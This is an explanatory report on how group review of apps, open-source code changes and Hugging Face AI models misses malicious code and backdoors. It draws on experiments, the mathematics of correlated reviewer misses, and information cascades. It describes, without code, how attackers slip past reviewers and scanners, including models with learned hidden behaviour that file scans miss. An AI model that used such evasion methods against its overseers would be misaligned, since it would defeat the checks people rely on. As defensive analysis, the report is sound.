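# How group review of software and AI models misses malicious content

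## How shared review works and what a second reviewer should add

Somebody other than the author checks most software before the public runs it. App stores examine apps. Open-source projects, which publish their code and take contributions from outsiders, read each proposed change before accepting it, a practice called code review. Websites that distribute AI models scan the files. Often several people or tools take part, on the theory that one will catch what another misses.

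Shared review still misses some malicious code, meaning code added on purpose to harm the people who run it or to give somebody hidden access to their machines. A common form is the backdoor, a hidden function that a chosen input or condition triggers. AI models can have backdoors too. How much a second or third reviewer helps depends on who they are, whether they already know an earlier reviewer's verdict, and whether an objection stops the release.

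### An app, a code change and a model

Apple reviews every iPhone app submitted to its store, along with every later update. PC Gamer's *Apple employs 500 people to check every single App Store submission manually* reported that software checked submissions for rule violations and copycat apps before close to 500 employees reviewed them manually. Apple's systems now also flag suspicious changes in app updates so that human reviewers can concentrate on them, according to the company's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). A reviewer may therefore know the software's assessment before opening the app.

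The best-known description of the human step in Apple's app review is MacRumors' *Apple's Difficult App Store Decisions Determined by Executive Review Board* (2019), which may be out of date. It reports that each reviewer claimed a batch of apps through a web portal, tried them on a device, compared them with Apple's guidelines, and accepted, rejected or held each one. Apple expected each reviewer to handle 50 to 100 apps a day, which leaves about five to ten minutes per app in an eight-hour day.

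On this description, one person's acceptance is enough to approve an app. A developer can appeal a rejection to an App Review Board, according to Apple's *App Review*, and 9to5Mac (2019) reported that a board of executives met weekly to make the final decision on controversial apps. These additional reviewers therefore see apps that have already drawn an objection. A malicious app that the first reviewer accepts may never reach them unless a user reports it.

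Open-source projects review changes more publicly. For the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the contributor emails the change (a "patch") to a mailing list and to the maintainer of the affected part. A maintainer has the right to accept changes to a project and publish its releases. Under the kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, a satisfied reviewer offers a line beginning "Reviewed-by", and the author copies it into the next version of the patch unless the patch has changed substantially. Everybody who opens the new version can see who has already approved. A line from a reviewer known for being thorough normally makes the patch more likely to be accepted. Another line, "Acked-by", is less formal and may cover only the part of the patch that affects the signer's own code. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, has the final say, but very few patches go through him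 directly, so in practice the maintainers make most decisions.

Many other projects use GitHub, the largest host of open-source code. Anyone who can read a project there can review a proposed change by commenting, approving it, or requesting changes. A request for changes is purely informational unless the project has set a rule that makes it binding. According to GitHub, owners and administrators can also merge a change that nobody has approved.

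Publishing an AI model takes the fewest formal steps. On Hugging Face, a public hub for models, the uploader adds the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), writes a description and switches the model to public. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* includes no approval step for the hub's staff. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, scanners check every file each time the uploader saves a change. If a scanner finds a file unsafe, users see a warning and the hub advises the owner to remove it.

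The hub shows results from several scanners, but the person downloading the model decides whether to use it. Since October 2025 the scanners have included VirusTotal (2025), a malware-analysis service. Files in the pickle format can run code when a user loads the model, so the hub lists the functions they import and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that this check is not foolproof and leaves the judgement to the user. These scans look for dangerous code, so they can miss a model that has learned a harmful hidden behaviour but contains no such code. People who notice a problem later can report the model, which opens a public discussion under the rules in Hugging Face's *Moderation*.

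### Malicious code and honest mistakes

Most of what reviewers find is not malicious. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, usually made by mistake, but malicious code can consist of exactly the same lines. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025), in *ROSA*, give an example in sudo, a tool that lets a Linux user run commands with another user's rights. A short addition to the password check makes sudo accept one fixed password from anyone. Those lines are a backdoor if an attacker added them, but an accidental vulnerability if a programmer added them while debugging and forgot to remove them.

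Reading the code often doesn't show whether a flaw was deliberate or accidental. A good backdoor can be indistinguishable from an ordinary programming mistake, according to GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021), so investigators turn to other signs, such as a hijacked account. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of ten practitioners from eight companies, who found it very hard to determine intent from a single commit (one recorded change to the code). They thought it might also be necessary to consider the contributor's past and the later effects of the change. At a meeting six months earlier, summarised in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), participants held that only the outcome of a commit reveals its intent, and several assumed that any commit might be hostile. These are the opinions of small groups, not measurements, though the groups included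 people who deal with the problem for a living.

A reviewer does not need to prove intent to reject a dangerous change. Intent matters more afterward, because an honest mistake only requires fixing the flaw, but if the change was an attack, the project also has to review everything else the same person contributed.

The second difference from an ordinary bug is that the author is working against the reviewer. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) uses the term "maliciously misleading code" for source code designed to look benign. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025) reports that a participant in a government meeting expected attackers to imitate memory errors, because C and C++ programs already have so many genuine ones. An attacker can also spread a malicious change over several commits, since a commit may look harmless alone and become malicious only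 in combination with others (*S3C2 Summit 2024-09*, 2025). Attackers can also earn the maintainer's trust first, as happened with the backdoor discovered in 2024 in the compression library xz.

Unlike a programmer who makes a mistake, an attacker chooses where to put a flaw and will prefer a place where nobody looks. GitHub observed that attackers know mature projects review changes carefully, so they often tamper with the software at the point of distribution instead. A group's record of catching accidental bugs is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against someone who has studied its habits.

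Malicious items are also rare, at least among those that reviewers see. In 2025 Apple reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions and rejected over 2 million. Just over 22,000 were rejected for hidden or undocumented features, about one submission in 400. That is a rough guide at best, because a hidden feature may not be malicious and the count excludes whatever Apple missed. Much of the remaining work is routine. Apple reports that over 40% of unresolved issues concern apps that crash, contain placeholder text or are otherwise incomplete.

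Older data from open-source software show a similar pattern. In a random sample of 521 security advisories (public notices about flawed packages), GitHub found that 17% concerned explicitly malicious behaviour. But most of those packages had few users, and only 0.2% of the alerts GitHub sent to developers about their dependencies (the outside software a program relies on) involved malicious activity.

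### What the numbers promise

The hope behind shared review has a simple mathematical form. Let p be a reviewer's detection rate, the share of malicious items that the reviewer flags. The reviewer misses a share 1 − p. If a miss by one reviewer makes a miss by the next no more likely, the shares multiply, and all n reviewers miss (1 − p)^n of the items. If any single flag blocks the release, the group catches

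1 − (1 − p)^n

As an illustration, if each reviewer independently has a 60% chance of detecting malicious content, a second reviewer raises the chance of detection to 84% and a third raises it to 93.6%.

Shared review depends on the reviewers' misses being unrelated. In this report, independent review means that each person reaches a verdict before seeing anyone else's. This helps, but reviewers who never communicate can still miss the same things because they had the same training, use the same tools or look at the same files. When all the reviewers in a group miss a kind of threat for the same reason, they have a shared blind spot.

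Suppose that 20% of threats fall into one. Perhaps every reviewer reads the source code, and in a fifth of attacks the tampering is in the finished package. Each reviewer still catches 60% of all threats, so each must be catching 75% of those outside the blind spot (0.6 divided by 0.8). For three reviewers the result is

0.8 × (1 − 0.25^3) = 0.7875

or about 79%. The group now misses 21% of threats instead of 6.4%, and no number of additional reviewers of the same sort will take it past 80%. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each of them scores 60% either way.

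| Reviewers | Threats caught, misses unrelated | Threats caught, 20% shared blind spot | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 19% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 78.8% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 79.9% | 41.0% |

The 79% detection rate applies only if attackers choose their methods without regard to the reviewers. An attacker who knows about the blind spot will use it every time, and the group will detect none of those attacks.

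Even a partial blind spot lowers the share of threats a group catches if its reviewers have it in common. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of one half of the threats and 30% of the other half, which again averages 60%. Three reviewers then catch about 83%, rather than the 93.6% they would catch if their misses were independent, because the items the first reviewer misses are mostly ones the others also find hard. The same thing happens to some degree whenever the reviewers find the same items harder than others.

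The last column of the table shows how adding reviewers increases false alarms. If each reviewer flags 10% of the harmless items, and their false alarms are unrelated, three reviewers together flag about 27% of them. When threats are rare, these false alarms far outnumber the threats caught. Suppose 250 of 100,000 items, or one in 400, are malicious. A single reviewer flags 150 of the malicious items and 9,975 harmless ones. Three reviewers without a blind spot flag 234 malicious items and about 27,000 harmless ones. Only one in 117 flagged items is then a real threat, compared with one in 68 for the single reviewer.

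Someone has to investigate all of those false alarms, so an organisation may not want every objection to stop a release. It could instead require objections from two of the three reviewers. With the same illustrative rates, false alarms fall to 2.8%, but detection falls to 64.8%, hardly better than with one reviewer. Most of the expected gain from adding reviewers therefore depends on letting a single objection stop a release. On GitHub, a reviewer's objection doesn't block anything unless the project has turned on a rule that allows it to.

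### "Enough eyeballs"

Open-source developers have long had an optimistic slogan about shared review: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The programmer Eric Raymond made this claim in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay about how Linux came to be, and named it Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds. The longer version, reproduced in university course notes on the essay, is that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will characterise almost every problem quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone.

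In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond reasoned from the "Delphi effect", the finding that the averaged opinion of many observers is more reliable than that of one observer picked at random. He added that contributors to Linux select themselves. They use the software, run into a problem, learn how the code works and produce a plausible fix.

That is a reasonable account of debugging, but it does not apply well to malicious code. The process starts when a user runs into a problem, and a competent backdoor causes ordinary users no problems. Kokkonis and colleagues point out that a well-made backdoor does not crash the program even when somebody triggers it.

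For malicious code, the slogan depends on two assumptions. One is that people look. Kokkonis and colleagues note that searching for backdoors by hand takes so much labour that often nobody does it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a number of developers have tuned out even the kernel's main mailing list because it carries so many messages. As a result, even mistakes that nobody was trying to hide can last for years, and GitHub found that ordinary vulnerabilities of this kind often went undetected for more than four. GitHub also checked whether the most popular packages, which have the most eyes on them, had only milder flaws. This was true in one collection of packages, but in another the biggest packages had critical flaws, and GitHub concluded that critical vulnerabilities pass code review as easily as minor ones.

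The other assumption is that people review independently, but normal review procedures make this difficult. Apple's reviewers see flags from an automated system, and visitors to Hugging Face see the scanners' verdicts before deciding whether to download. A second kernel reviewer may open a patch that already carries the first reviewer's name and approval, and can easily give that approval more weight than the code.

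## What a single reviewer catches

How much a group catches depends first on p, the detection rate of one reviewer. Measuring p for malicious code is expensive, because somebody has to write convincing malware, mix it with harmless programs and pay skilled people to search for it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this for Android phone apps in the early 2010s. Most of the other experiments below used ordinary flaws, and their results apply only partly to malicious code.

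### Hunting for planted malware

DARPA hired five companies to write both harmless and malicious apps, and researchers at the University of Washington tried to identify the malicious ones. Ernst, Just and colleagues report in *Collaborative Verification of Information Flow for a High-Assurance App Store* that the companies delivered 72 apps, 57 of which had a hidden malicious function. Nearly all of the 20 people who wrote the apps were full-time security analysts. They had the source code of the researchers' detection tool and the researchers' own analysis of its weaknesses, and they used the researchers' results for the first three batches of apps to make later malware harder to find.

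Forty-seven of the malicious apps sent data where it should not have gone. One game needed access to the user's photos to display them and to the internet to post high scores, but it also uploaded the photos. A reviewer who compared each permission with the app's description would have found nothing wrong, because only the combination was malicious. The other ten apps did other harm, such as draining the battery. One backup app swapped digits in the phone numbers it saved.

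For the third and fifth of the five batches, DARPA also hired a control team of four PhD students, who had on average 11 years of experience with Java but only half a year with Android. Using standard analysis tools, they spent an average of 9.5 hours on each app in the third batch and classified 60% of the apps correctly. In the fifth they spent 2.3 hours per app and got 63% right. The Washington researchers used a purpose-built checker that traces where an app sends sensitive data. They needed 42 minutes per app in the third batch and got 80% right. In the fifth they needed 1.25 hours per app and got 75% right. Apple's reviewers would have five to ten minutes per app on the workload that MacRumors described.

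These percentages measure accuracy (the share of all apps, malicious and harmless, that a team classified correctly), not detection rates. Since 79% of the whole set was malicious, a person who called every app malicious without opening any would have scored 79%. If the control team's two batches had the same mix as the whole set, the team did much worse than that. Ernst and colleagues give the mix only for all 72 apps, and the project's official final report, the University of Washington's *Static Program Analysis for Reliable, Trusted Apps* (2017), repeats the same totals and accuracy figures. If half the apps in a batch were harmless, calling them all malicious would have scored only 50% there.

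The batches were also small, about 14 apps on average, so a single verdict could change a team's score by seven percentage points. The difference between 60% and 63% is therefore too small to be meaningful, as is the researchers' apparent decline from 80% to 75%. Their lead over the control team appeared in both batches, which makes it more believable. But the researchers had invented the checker and knew it well. They acknowledge that they may have been unusually skilled or lucky, or that the checker may have become tuned to these five companies' malware.

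A second test used 52 apps from the same DARPA programme, 42 of them malicious. Most were real apps to which a contractor had added malicious behaviour, using a tool that made the additions hard to find by comparing the app with the original. Liang, Keep and colleagues (2013), in *Sound and Precise Malware Analysis for Android via Pushdown Reachability*, had five students classify the apps with two versions of Anadroid, a program that marks suspicious behaviour and leaves the verdict to the analyst. Each student judged different apps in the two rounds. The newer version works out more precisely which parts of an app can run after an error, so it gives the analyst fewer false leads. The students spent about 68 minutes per app and were right 71% of the time with the older version, compared with about 26 minutes and 95% with the newer one.

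Here too most of the apps were malicious, so calling all of them malicious would have scored 81%. The students did worse than that with the older version and clearly better with the newer one. If they used the older version first, practice may explain some of the improvement.

Accuracy does not determine the detection rate, but it does limit it. Let m be the share of apps that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Then

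accuracy = m × d + (1 − m) × (1 − f)

For a given accuracy, d is lowest if the reviewers flagged no harmless apps and highest if they flagged every harmless app. The table applies this to both tests, assuming each DARPA batch had the same mix as the full set of 72.

| Reviewers and tools | Time per app | Accuracy | Possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control team, standard tools, batch 3 | 9.5 hours | 60% | 49–76% |
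| Control team, standard tools, batch 5 | 2.3 hours | 63% | 53–80% |
| Ernst and colleagues, own checker, batch 3 | 42 minutes | 80% | 75–100% |
| Ernst and colleagues, own checker, batch 5 | 1.25 hours | 75% | 68–95% |
| Liang and colleagues, older Anadroid | 1.13 hours | 71% | 64–88% |
| Liang and colleagues, newer Anadroid | 26 minutes | 95% | 94–100% |

The upper ends of the control team's ranges are unrealistic, because they would require the team to flag harmless apps more often than malicious ones. If the team did no worse than guessing, its detection rate was between 49% and 67% in one batch and between 53% and 72% in the other. On these assumptions, competent programmers who knew they were looking for malware and had hours for each app missed about 30% to 50% of the malicious ones.

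The results for the newer Anadroid look excellent, but they don't establish the false alarm rate. An accuracy of 95% means about three wrong verdicts in 52. If all of these were false alarms, the students flagged about three of the ten harmless apps. That rate would be too high for an app store in which one submission in 400 is malicious.

Ernst and colleagues also list which malicious apps their checker exposed, which gives a true detection rate. It caught 45 of 57, or 79%. (They report 82%, or 47 of 57, but they list two of those 47 as apps the checker would catch only after a planned extension.) It caught none of the ten whose malicious behaviour had nothing to do with the flow of data. Those ten, 18% of the malware, are a real example of a shared blind spot, because a second reviewer with the same checker would miss them too. However, Ernst and colleagues intended stores to combine their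 checker with other tools.

The checker also found eight apps with exploitable functions that the companies had not noticed, although they had written or modified the apps themselves to hide malicious content in them. One navigation app sent the phone's identification number along with the user's position, so the server could link the position to a particular device.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

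The students in the DARPA tests knew that many of the apps might be malicious. A developer who reviews a colleague's change usually has no such warning and is thinking about whether the code works and is readable. To find out how much this matters, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review the same change online. The change was 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service, and it contained two vulnerabilities. The program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers have long been able to break.

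Braz and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group received no special instruction. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two received the same instruction and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general items, and the other's had seven items chosen to fit this change.

| Group | Found the logged password | Found the weak protection |
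|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Across the three instructed groups, 46% of reviewers found the logged password and 62% found the weak protection. Braz and colleagues give the last figure in the table as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%, and the count of 28 is consistent with their overall total of 80 finds.

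A few sentences of instruction made a large difference. Without them, 8 of 33 reviewers (24%) found at least one of the two vulnerabilities, and nobody found both. With them, 84 of 117 (72%) found at least one, which is three times the share. The paper reports that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but eight is the ratio of the odds, and the probability rose by less.

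Braz and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the checklists. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could not rule out a moderate benefit, but more than half of the participants with the tailored list missed the logged password, even though the list pointed almost directly to both problems. Some participants ignored the list or read it only after finishing the review. Others were reminded to ask whether a method was safe but lacked the knowledge to answer. One participant who considered the MD5 question decided that MD5 was a good choice.

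People who had received no instruction gave similar reasons for missing problems. Many said they had been concentrating on something other than security or did not know enough about it, and three thought finding the weak password protection was not their job. Knowledge also explains some of the successes. The only uninstructed person who noticed the logged password worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about this mistake.

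In an earlier study, Braz and colleagues showed developers a code change with a common, easily detected vulnerability. Many of those who missed it at first found it after being warned that it was there, but 60 participants still could not find it.

All of this evidence concerns accidental flaws, which nobody had tried to disguise. The instruction worked because reviewers could see the problems once they thought to look, but an attacker can hide them. The DARPA control team was looking for malware from the start and still got about four in ten verdicts wrong, so warning reviewers is probably necessary for finding malicious code but clearly not enough. Warnings may also lead to more false alarms, but Braz and colleagues counted the vulnerabilities that reviewers found and did not report how many false ones they raised.

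### The end of the list

Even within a single change, reviewers pay more attention to some lines than to others. GitHub and other common review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a bug's place in the list affects whether reviewers find it. They gave 106 participants a change with five files of similar length, two of which contained an ordinary bug. About half of the participants had one of these files first in the list and the other last, and the rest had them in the reverse order.

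One bug was a discount calculation that left out customers at a certain membership level. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found it, but only 18 of 50 (36%) did when the file came last. The other was a missing "break" command, which made the program apply the wrong shipping cost. 52% found this bug when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Most did not believe that a file's position had influenced them.

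The same pattern appears in everyday work. Fregnan and colleagues studied 219,476 proposed changes to 138 popular Java projects on GitHub and found that files listed later received fewer comments, even after they accounted for the size of the change, the number of commenters and the tendency of test files to come late in the alphabet. The correlation was weak (about −0.2), and comments are only a rough measure of attention.

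These experiments haven't shown this effect with malicious code, but it would matter there because whoever writes a change can influence what it contains and how large it is. The effect also limits how much a second reviewer can add. If both reviewers start at the top of the same list, their attention is likely to drop in the same place, so their misses are correlated.

### Experience, and the number of reviewers needed

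Better reviewers are hard to identify in advance. In another experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Years of professional experience also made no significant difference in the experiments by Braz and colleagues and by Fregnan and colleagues.

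More specific habits may matter more. In the study by Braz and colleagues, people who said they actively thought about vulnerabilities when writing code were more likely to notice the logged password. Among Fregnan and colleagues' participants, those who found one bug were no more likely than the others to find the second, so catching one problem does not show that the rest of the change is clean.

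If nobody finds everything, a project needs several reviewers, and Braz and colleagues cite the experiment with 30 developers as a reason to think that manual review could become impractical for this reason. Their own results allow a rough estimate of how many. Suppose a project draws reviewers at random from the same pool and keeps them apart. If each has a probability p of finding a particular flaw, the number needed for a 95% chance that at least one finds it is

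n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For the logged password, a project would need five reviewers if they had the security instruction and 98 if they did not. For the weak password protection, it would need four with the instruction and 13 without. Only one reviewer without the instruction caught the logged password, so the figure of 98 is only a rough indication of scale. Still, the comparison suggests that one sentence telling reviewers what to look for can help more than adding many reviewers.

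Real projects would need more people than this, because members of one team tend to share blind spots, such as not knowing that MD5 is unsafe.

### Flaws that escape in practice

Experiments use a handful of flaws that researchers chose. To see what reviewers miss in real work, Paul, Turzo and Bosu studied code reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system for laptops, in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021). In a case-control study, they compared 516 reviews in which somebody pointed out a security defect with 374 in which reviewers approved a change that contained one.

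Reviewers caught some kinds of defect far more often than others. They caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, and 71 of 75 failures to release memory or another resource properly. But they missed 72 of 81 defects in input checking, 58 of 66 in access control (which decides who may do what), and 62 of 65 cases in which a program used a resource after releasing it. Paul and colleagues concluded that reviewers tend to catch problems that show up in a few lines and miss those they could recognise only by running the program or understanding a much larger part of it.

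These proportions are not detection rates. Paul and colleagues collected the two groups separately, searching review comments for caught defects and the project's bug records for missed ones, so the ratio depends partly on how many of each they found. Neither group includes defects that nobody has discovered yet. The comparison between types of defect is more reliable, although the pattern may differ in other projects. In the Chromium browser, a related project, reviews mostly missed buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. In the Chromium OS data, errors of this general kind were more common among the caught defects than the missed ones, by 42 to 16.

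Paul and colleagues also looked at the circumstances of each review. The best predictor of whether a reviewer had caught the defect was the number of directories (folders of files) the change affected. Each additional directory lowered the odds of catching it by roughly a quarter. The odds were 4.55 times as high if the change was meant to fix a bug, perhaps because reviewers look harder at code that has already caused trouble. They were also higher when the reviewer had done a larger share of the file's earlier reviews, and when the review took longer. The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

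Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were less likely to have caught the defect. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may have been tired or short of time, or that security takes a skill that routine reviewing does not teach. Data of this kind cannot distinguish between these explanations, or rule out that busy reviewers receive harder changes.

These were mostly honest mistakes, but an attacker could pick a type of flaw that reviewers tend to miss. The sudo backdoor described earlier is a failure of access control, a type that Chromium OS reviewers usually missed.

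### When threats are rare

The DARPA tests were easier than real review in one important way. About four apps in five were malicious, so the students encountered malware constantly and had good reason to keep looking. In an app store or an open-source project, a reviewer can go for weeks without seeing any. Even accidental security problems seldom come up. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, searched 432,585 review comments from four large open-source projects and found only 614 that pointed out a security defect, about one in 700. Their keyword search will have missed some, but not enough to make such comments common.

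When people search for something rare, they miss a larger share of the targets that do appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a typical experiment, participants look through a long series of images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, and the researchers vary how many images contain one. There are two common explanations for the effect, which can both be true. People who rarely find a target give up sooner on each image, and they need stronger evidence before they report one.

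A reviewer who becomes more reluctant to flag items can miss many more malicious ones without getting any worse at telling them from harmless ones. Suppose the reviewer gives each item a score for how suspicious it seems. Harmless items average 0 and malicious ones average 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the reviewer flags everything above 1, the detection rate is 84% and the false alarm rate is 16%. If the reviewer flags only items above 2, the detection rate falls to 50% and the false alarm rate to 2.3%.

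When one item in 400 is malicious, reviewers face strong pressure to raise the threshold for flagging items. At the lower threshold, a reviewer produces about 75 false alarms for every threat caught, compared with about 18 at the higher one. Colleagues will complain about the false alarms long before anybody notices the missed threats. A reviewer who approves everything is right 399 times out of 400, but would have done very badly in the DARPA tests.

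In the experiment with 30 developers, those who reported more of the real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. This offers some support for the idea that people differ in how readily they raise an objection, as well as in skill.

A code review can take hours, much longer than a glance at a suitcase. None of the code-review experiments above varied how often malicious items appeared, so the size of the effect on code reviewers is unknown. If code reviewers also miss more malicious items when those items are rare, the control team's detection rate of roughly 50% to 70% overstates what people doing the same work would catch on an ordinary day.

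## Deferring to the verdicts of earlier reviewers

A change that a competent reviewer has approved is less likely to be malicious than one nobody has read, so a second reviewer is right to take the approval into account. But doing so can lead them to approve a change that looked wrong to them. Two economics papers from 1992 explain how this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly.

### Information cascades

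*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of a hundred people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each of them also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person can infer the first person's tip, which cancels out their own and leaves only the 51% chance, so they go to A as well. They would have gone there whatever their tip was, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and is in the same position as the second. The same is true of everyone after them. All hundred eat at A, although the tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

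If the second person had followed their own tip, the third would have seen one choice for each restaurant and gone to B, and so would everyone else. By joining the first person, the second deprives everyone behind them of information. Banerjee calls this a "herd externality" and shows that people who don't yet know their place in line may all prefer a rule that keeps the first few from seeing each other's choices.

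Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave the effect its name. An information cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own evidence. In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin. Once the first two people have made the same choice, everyone else copies it. If each person's own evidence is right with probability p, the probability that a long line of people settles on the right choice is

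p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

If each person alone would be right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), a crowd of any size is right 75% of the time, which is little better. A majority vote of just 11 people judging separately would be right 92% of the time. Cascades also start quickly, and even if each person's evidence is hardly better than a coin toss, the chance that none has begun after ten people is below one in 1,000.

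Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe a researcher who submits a paper to one journal after another. A referee who knows that two journals have already rejected the paper will lean towards rejecting it too. Only rejections can build up, because the first acceptance ends the process. In software review, by contrast, if a single objection stops a release, later reviewers see only items that everyone before them approved, so only a cascade of approvals is possible.

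### What one visible approval does

Suppose that one item in 100 is malicious, and that each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding a malicious item suspicious and a 30% chance of finding a harmless one suspicious. Suppose also that missing a malicious item is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. A reviewer should then flag an item whenever the odds that it is malicious are higher than 1 to 50.

Before anyone reads the item, the odds are 1 to 99. If the first reviewer sees something wrong, the odds become

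1 × 0.7 : 99 × 0.3 = 7 : 297

or about 1 to 42. That is above the threshold, so the reviewer flags the item. If the item looks fine, the odds fall to 1 to 231 and the reviewer approves it. Either way, the verdict reveals what the first reviewer saw.

The second reviewer sees an approval and can infer that the item looked fine to the first. If it looks wrong to the second, the odds are

1 × 0.3 × 0.7 : 99 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 1 : 99

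The two readings cancel out, which returns the odds to their starting point below the threshold, so the second reviewer approves an item that looked wrong. The third reviewer knows that the second would have approved it either way, so they learn nothing from that approval and make the same calculation. Later reviewers do the same, so even ten approvals contain only the first reviewer's evidence.

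A single approval is enough to start the cascade because most items are harmless. Objections influence later reviewers less. If the first reviewer's objection did not end the review, the second reviewer would still decide based on their own reading. Only two objections in a row would make a third reviewer flag an item that looked fine to them.

The table compares this sequence with other arrangements. The last column gives the weighted total of errors per 10,000 items, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 50.

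| Arrangement | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 30% | 4,470 |
| Three in sequence, approvals visible | 70% | 30% | 4,470 |
| Three independent, any one can block | 97.3% | 65.7% | 6,639 |
| Three independent, two must object | 78.4% | 21.6% | 3,218 |

The second and third reviewers in the sequence add nothing. Three independent reviewers who can each block an item catch nearly all the malicious ones, but they also stop about two-thirds of the harmless ones. At these costs, that is worse than approving everything unread, which would cost 5,000. The best of these arrangements uses independent reviewers and requires two objections to block an item. Blocking on a single objection is better only if a miss costs more than 231 times as much as a false alarm. That may well be true of a backdoor in a widely used library, when a false alarm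 takes up an hour of somebody's time.

The cascade also starts later when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If it is 150 times as bad, odds of 1 to 99 that an item is malicious are enough to justify an objection, so the second reviewer trusts their own reading despite the first approval. The cascade then begins with the third reviewer, and the sequence detects 91% of malicious items.

A more accurate second reviewer can also prevent the cascade. At the original costs, a reviewer who reads items correctly more than about 82% of the time should object to something that looks wrong even after a colleague with 70% accuracy has approved it. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if the most accurate person goes first, everyone else follows, so they suggest that a group may do better if its best-informed members decide last. With one reviewer at 85% accuracy and one at 70%, the pair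 detects 85% of malicious items if the better reviewer goes first and 95.5% if that reviewer goes second, but the false alarm rate also rises from 15% to 40.5%. Bikhchandani and colleagues doubt that groups would adopt this order on their own, since the best-informed people have the least reason to wait.

A cascade is easy to break because it rests on so little evidence. After ten approvals, one public report of a problem would bring the odds back to 1 to 99 if it were as reliable as a single reviewer's reading. The next reviewer to see something wrong would then flag the item. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of public information in their own model of 1,000 people whose evidence was right 75% of the time. The group ended up in the right cascade 81% of the time without public information, and 98% of the time with an average of ten pieces of it over the whole sequence.

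The model assumes that people see one another's verdicts but not the reasons for them. If each reviewer instead wrote down what they saw and left the decision to the last, the last reviewer could combine all three observations. Detection would then be 78.4% and false alarms 21.6%, the same as when two objections are required. So in theory, showing later reviewers a comment should have a quite different effect from showing them an approval.

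The example assumes that everyone still reads the item with full care, but real reviewers may put in less effort when they share a task.

### Votes that follow votes

Many open-source projects record verdicts as scores that everybody can see. In OpenStack, which makes software for running cloud services, a reviewer can vote +1 for a change, but only senior "core" reviewers can vote +2. OpenStack's review guide encourages projects to require two +2 votes before merging a change, and says that the core reviewer who casts the second +2 would generally approve the change at the same time. The second core reviewer is therefore often the last person who could stop a bad change, and can see a colleague's +2 while deciding.

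Thongtanunam and Hassan (2021), in *Review Dynamics and Their Impact on Software Quality*, examined 83,750 patches from OpenStack and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. They tested how well they could predict a reviewer's vote from eight measures of what the reviewer could see, including earlier votes and comments and the patch author's standing in the project. Their statistical model accounted for characteristics of the patch, such as the number of added lines, and for some reviewers being more lenient than others.

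Reviewers were more likely to vote for a patch when a larger share of the earlier votes were positive, when there were fewer earlier comments, and when they had often reviewed the same author's work. Together, these visible signals predicted votes better than the patch's own characteristics did. Thongtanunam and Hassan quote an OpenStack reviewer who said "I will +2 it" since a colleague had "already +1'd this patch as well". Another voted −1 to support an earlier reviewer's objection.

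The correlation between votes does not prove that reviewers defer to each other, because the reviewers are judging the same patch. Suppose half of all patches are good and half are poor, and every reviewer approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the poor ones without seeing anyone else's vote. The second reviewer would then approve 75% of the patches that the first approved and 37.5% of those that the first rejected. The number of added lines is a poor measure of quality, so controlling for it cannot remove much of this correlation. The reviewer who gave a colleague's vote as the reason for a +2 is more direct, though anecdotal, evidence of deference.

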